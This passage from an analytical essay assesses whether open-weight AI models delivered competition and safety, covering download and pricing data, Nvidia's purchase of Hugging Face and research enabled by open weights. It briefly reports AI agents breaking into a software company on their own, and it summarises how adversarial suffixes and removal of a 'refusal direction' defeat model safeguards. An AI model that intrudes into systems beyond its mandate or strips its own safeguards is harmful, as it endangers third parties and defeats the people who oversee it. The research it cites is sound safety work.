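Critics of the companies can fairly point out that keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack. A ban on open models would not have helped, and it would have deprived Hugging Face of the tool it used to investigate. The companies' control over their own systems failed after they had asked the public to trust it.

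The same incidents count against LeCun's view. He expected people to remain in charge of AI because he saw no link between intelligence and wanting to dominate, but OpenAI's agents needed no such desire to break into a software company. The incidents show that capable systems can cause real harm without a malicious user, which was a large part of what the companies had warned about, though they don't show that human extinction is likely.

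They also do not show that closed models are more dangerous than open ones of equal ability. The models most capable of hacking in 2026 were closed, and their developers were testing them in unusually risky ways. Once OpenAI knew what its agents were doing, it could shut them down. If a similar group of agents ran on an open model, only the people operating the computers could stop it, and the model's developer might never learn that it existed.

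## Whether openness brought the competition and safety its advocates promised

In 2023, critics of AI risk warnings promised that open models would bring more competition and safety, and said that regulation could deprive the public of both. People now use open models far more than they did then.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Anyone who expected regulation to end open models within three years was wrong. This does not prove that the warnings about regulation were baseless, because they concerned bans and licensing schemes that Congress never passed, and a defender of open models might credit the warnings with stopping them.

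### Who publishes strong open models

At first, the most popular open models came from Europe, entirely because of Mistral. Meta's Llama 3 then gave the United States the lead, and Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, almost twice Llama's total.

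Download counts are a poor guide to which strong models people rely on. Automated systems download the same small model repeatedly, while a company that runs a large model on its own servers for a year may count once. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights make up about three quarters of downloads. But Lambert and Brand also compared each country's best open model on two public rankings of ability, and the Chinese models had led since late 2024.

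American companies still publish capable open models, including Google's Gemma family. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and the larger of OpenAI's two open models each drew roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads that Lambert and Brand set as a target for models of their size. Llama's share of use has fallen since Meta changed its policy. In January 2025 it handled 37.4% of the text that the leading open models processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. A year later it no longer appeared in the count.

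LeCun feared that a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would control what people read. Openness has so far produced more suppliers, but most of the successful ones are in China. Depending on them is less worrying than depending on a closed Chinese service, because anyone can retrain an open model or run it outside China.

### Prices, usage and revenue

Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) reported that open-weight models from five Chinese companies held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly usage. By October, Chinese developers' models received about 48% of requests there, and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3%, according to Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026). DeepSeek charged as little as 15 cents per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $2 for GPT-6.1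 Sol and Anthropic charged $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, about 13 and 27 times as much.

DeepSeek also has to compete with other sellers of its own model. The Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reported in *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* that more than 40 providers offered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter. Competition among them, along with a technique for reusing work on repeated text, had brought the average input price below one cent per million tokens. A closed developer can avoid this kind of competition because it decides who may resell its model.

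Prices per token exaggerate the saving from open models, because some models use many more tokens than others. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many per request as its predecessor. On the British hacking tests, GLM-5.2 cost about 40% as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6, a much smaller difference than in their prices per token.

Usage also looks very different from revenue. The software company Vercel runs a gateway that connects businesses' applications to AI models, and Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives figures for July. Open-weight models processed 36% of the tokens but received 8.6% of the spending. Anthropic processed 29.8% and received 65.1%. Dividing each share of spending by the share of tokens gives the price relative to the gateway's average:

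open-weight models: 8.6 ÷ 36 ≈ 0.24

Anthropic: 65.1 ÷ 29.8 ≈ 2.18

Customers paid about nine times as much for an Anthropic token as for an open-weight one. In its first report on the state of open-source AI, Mozilla found a similar split across a wider market, where open models handled about a third of usage but earned 4% of revenue. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it had no reason to understate their success.

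| Source and period | Measure | Open-weight or Chinese models | Largest closed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, July 2026 | Tokens | 36% (open-weight) | 29.8% (Anthropic alone) |
| Vercel, July 2026 | Spending at list prices | 8.6% (open-weight) | 89% (four largest labs) |
| Dong-A Ilbo, October 2026 | Requests on OpenRouter | 48% (Chinese) | 40.3% (OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) |
| Mozilla, July 2026 | Revenue | 4% (open) | Not given |

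Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 111 trillion of OpenRouter's 210 trillion tokens, or 53%, in the week to 22 November. It was their thirtieth consecutive week in the lead.

None of these sources covers the whole market. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating Vercel's data as overall market share. Vercel's open-weight figures include only four Chinese developers, and neither gateway's data cover ChatGPT subscribers or companies that run open models privately. Revenue also understates how much customers gain from open models. If a business replaces a $100 bill for a closed model with a $15 bill for an open one, competition has saved it $85, but revenue figures count only the $15 spent on the open model.

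It is less clear whether open models have made the best closed ones cheaper. The average price of a token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July, but it would have stayed almost flat if customers had kept their June mix of models instead of moving to cheaper ones. Carey notes in *Mozilla Report* that the price of GPT-4's level of ability fell from $20 to 40 cents per million tokens in three years, and that Mozilla credits open models with most of that fall. Better chips and more efficient closed models must also have contributed, and nobody has separated the effects.

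*State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's records, concluded that price hardly matters to demand, because a model that cost 10% less was used only 0.5 to 0.7% more. But expensive models are usually better, so comparing different models cannot show what would happen if one cut its price. On Vercel's gateway, three-quarters of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their model mix between June and July. Many customers are willing to switch, though not for every task.

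### Why free models leave revenue concentrated

A customer might pay much more for a slightly better model if failures are expensive. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to fix a bug, and each failure costs $50 of an engineer's time. An open model charges $1 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a closed one charges $6 and succeeds 92% of the time. Including the cost of failures, the open model averages $11 per attempt and the closed one $10.

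open model: $1 + 0.20 × $50 = $11

closed model: $6 + 0.08 × $50 = $10

The closed model is the better buy even though it costs six times as much. If a failure cost only $10, the open model would be the better buy by $3 to $6.80. Open models therefore take over work where mistakes cost little. That work involves a lot of text but little money, and the closed developers keep the rest as long as they stay ahead. In Mozilla's report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on a demanding test of AI agents, while the best open model scored 67.9%.

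Closed models' lead is not permanent. Open models' share of spending on Vercel's gateway stayed below 4% until June, then more than doubled in a month. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for the whole increase, at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token. They were the first open models to take a meaningful share of the work that closed models had dominated.

Better models are only part of the closed developers' advantage. Running any model also takes computing power, and *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats openness, licence fees and computing costs separately. A developer that publishes its weights makes the model easier to adapt and may charge nothing for it, but the chips needed to run it cost the same. A chip shortage forced Moonshot to turn away subscribers in July.

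Distribution is another advantage. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and their subscriptions brought in about two thirds of OpenAI's revenue, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). Few of those people compare models before opening the app. The paper also models mathematically the danger that a company selling its AI to other app makers may give them worse service than it gives its own app. Its estimates for OpenAI rest on illustrative assumptions, so they do not show that this happens. Open weights offer some protection, because an app maker can move to a model that no competitor controls.

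Businesses also find open models harder to deploy than closed ones. Mozilla's survey found that 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had deployed one in a finished product, while 63% had deployed a closed one. Large companies were barely more likely to deploy open models than small ones. SlashData, which ran the survey, blamed a lack of mature tools and support.

Developers need capital to train their next model, and few newcomers can find a backer as large as Nvidia. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a $6 billion deal with Poolside, a coding start-up, to support open AI in the United States.

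None of these advantages came from a safety rule. American export controls, which Washington justifies on national security grounds, did add to one of them by making advanced chips scarcer for the Chinese companies that publish most of the strong open models.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Open models still depend on sites where people can find them, and that market is becoming more concentrated. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site, which holds over three million models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 billion*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had approached Nvidia's Jensen Huang about a sale.

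The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) quotes Huang's promise that the site would keep supporting models from every developer and that nobody would need Nvidia's chips to use it. Commenters pointed out that Nvidia could keep that promise and still make models run fastest on its own hardware. Nvidia has also published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, so it would be running the site where its own models compete for attention.

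The US Justice Department is reviewing the deal. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that officials have asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI". The review is part of a broader investigation of Nvidia and may not lead to a lawsuit. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so nobody can yet say how it will treat rivals.

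Huang's promise looks less secure than it did in September. He resigned as chief executive in November, and Delangue responded by pledging to keep fighting for open-source AI, as Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) reports. Nvidia had reinstated Huang by 24 November, according to *What are the various US federal and state probes faced by Nvidia* (2026), but a later chief executive could drop a policy that Huang announced in a blog post.

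The purchase could give Nvidia influence over which models people see first and which chips run them most easily. It would not let Nvidia cut off access to open models, because other sites carry them and users have their own copies. The chip supplier is buying an important distributor of open models without help from a safety law, whereas Andreessen warned of a cartel that regulators would protect.

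### The economists' statement

Thirty economists and other experts, including David Autor, Susan Athey and the Nobel laureate Claudia Goldin, made a more careful case for openness in Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*. They expected open-source AI to help new firms enter the market and challenge established ones, and to let nonprofits build tools when closed models cost too much. The growth of cheap open models supports much of this, but there is little evidence of the wider economic effect. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found few studies of it and relied on indirect signs, such as the nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, 98% more than the year before.

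The economists separated two meanings of safety that people often confuse. The first is giving developers and users what they need to make an application safe. A hospital with an open model can test it on the hospital's own cases, retrain it where it fails and keep using a version it trusts. The second is stopping malicious people from misusing AI. The signatories called openness "generally a boon" for the first and acknowledged a "vigorous debate" about the second. Retraining affects both, because a hospital can use it to correct a model's mistakes and a criminal can use it to remove the model's refusals.

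Their conclusion does not fit this distinction. They wrote that open-source AI would have an outsized positive effect "for very low cost", but the cost depends on how much misuse it allows, a question they had left open. Their two categories also omit AI systems that do harm on their own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

They offered encryption as a precedent. In the early years of the commercial internet, many politicians worried that strong encryption would help criminals communicate in secret. Governments eventually accepted it because online trade depended on it, and the economists wrote that most observers now think its benefits far outweigh its harm. They gave no figures, but the comparison has some merit. Like encryption software, model weights are easy to copy across borders, and a restriction that honest businesses obey may do little to stop criminals.

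Open AI models can do more for an attacker than encryption can. A thief who encrypts his messages still has to carry out the theft, while Kimi K3 has carried out a whole simulated network attack by itself. Specialists can also examine an encryption method step by step, which they cannot do with a model's weights. Online shops need encryption to take payments safely, but most could buy AI from a closed service. Restricting open models would therefore probably cost the economy less than restricting encryption would have, and might prevent more harm.

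### What researchers learned from open weights

Mozilla's 2023 joint statement sought investment for three purposes, the first of which was independent research. Some important safety findings did depend on open weights.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used an open model to find a weakness in closed ones. They looked for strings of characters that would make a chatbot answer a forbidden request. Their program used the weights of Vicuna, the $300 model in Sernau's memo, to calculate which changes to a string were most likely to produce an answer. It tried the best candidates and repeated the process. Some of the finished strings also worked on ChatGPT and Bard, and occasionally on Claude.

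Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They recorded each model's internal activity while it read harmful and harmless requests, then took the average difference between the two. The models largely stopped refusing when the researchers removed this pattern, and refused even harmless requests when they added it. The finding helps explain why users can strip an open model's safeguards so easily, but it also gave them a simple way to do it.

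Closed developers can support some research without publishing their models. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), had no access to GPT-4o's weights, but they used OpenAI's retraining service to teach the model to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. A company could also invite researchers to run an experiment like Arditi's on its premises, and British government testers have studied closed models with the safeguards switched off.

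Supervised access, however, gives researchers less independence than a downloaded model. The company chooses who may take part and can watch their work. It may also have to withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat an experiment on a downloaded model years later, without asking the company whose product they are criticising.

### Scrutiny without the training data

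Mozilla's second purpose was public accountability, including better tools for regulators to monitor large AI systems. A published model helps because the file does not change. If a journalist finds that the model gives women worse career advice than men, she can publish the test and others can repeat it on the same version. The developer of a closed model might change it before anyone could repeat the test.

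Most open-weight developers do not publish their training data, which limits what outsiders can discover. An investigator can sometimes get a model to repeat a passage from a pirated book, but failing to do so does not prove that the book was absent from the training data. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a developer trained a model on the questions in a public test, which would make its score meaningless. Lambert and Brand count a model as open regardless of what its developer discloses. A few developers release much more, such as the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data for its Olmo models.

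Publishing a model's weights can make monitoring harder, because only a closed developer has usage records that a law could require it to share with an auditor.

The promise of safety through scrutiny comes from an older idea in software, which the programmer Eric Raymond expressed in the 1990s as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". If a program lets people log in with an empty password, for example, a volunteer can find the line that skips the check and write a correction. The maintainers can then read the few altered lines, see why they work and send the repair to everyone.

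Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison in English but explains it in Welsh. No single weight contains that mistake, so a developer can't fix it by correcting a line of code and has to retrain the model on new examples. Nobody can tell from reading the changed numbers whether the repair works or has broken something else, so people have to test for both. The next person to retrain the model may also undo the repair by accident.

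Publishing code does not guarantee that anyone reads it carefully. Anthropic found hundreds of serious flaws in open-source projects whose code had been public all along.

Scrutiny by many people can still help with AI, because more testers will find more of a model's faults. They can also inspect the harness, the ordinary software around a model. Mozilla reports that changing the harness can affect performance more than changing the model, and that users approve agents' requests by default up to 93% of the time. A volunteer could add a warning before an agent deletes files, and others could check the change. This scrutiny works whether the model is open or closed.

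### Newcomers and what they build on

Mozilla's third purpose was to lower barriers for newcomers that want to build responsible AI. Lambert and Brand list Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and Nvidia among the recent entrants in open models. The first three are young companies that now compete with much larger ones, so the market is not closed to newcomers. But Nvidia was already one of the richest companies in the world, and Tencent and Xiaomi were among the largest in China when they began to publish popular models.

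It is less clear whether the newcomers are responsible. Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3, but government testers had found gaps in the safeguards of both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Open weights lower the barrier to entry for careless developers as well as careful ones.

Barriers to entry have fallen most for people who adapt existing models, as Sernau predicted in his memo. Hugging Face (2026) wrote that making a competitive model had never been more accessible to individual users. It also reported that most of the new models attracting attention on its site in 2025 were Chinese or derived from Chinese models.

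Most of these newcomers depend on one supplier. In February 2026, 69% of the new adaptations that Lambert and Brand counted started from Alibaba's Qwen, up from 1% two years earlier. Alibaba could keep its next model closed, as Meta did with some of its own.
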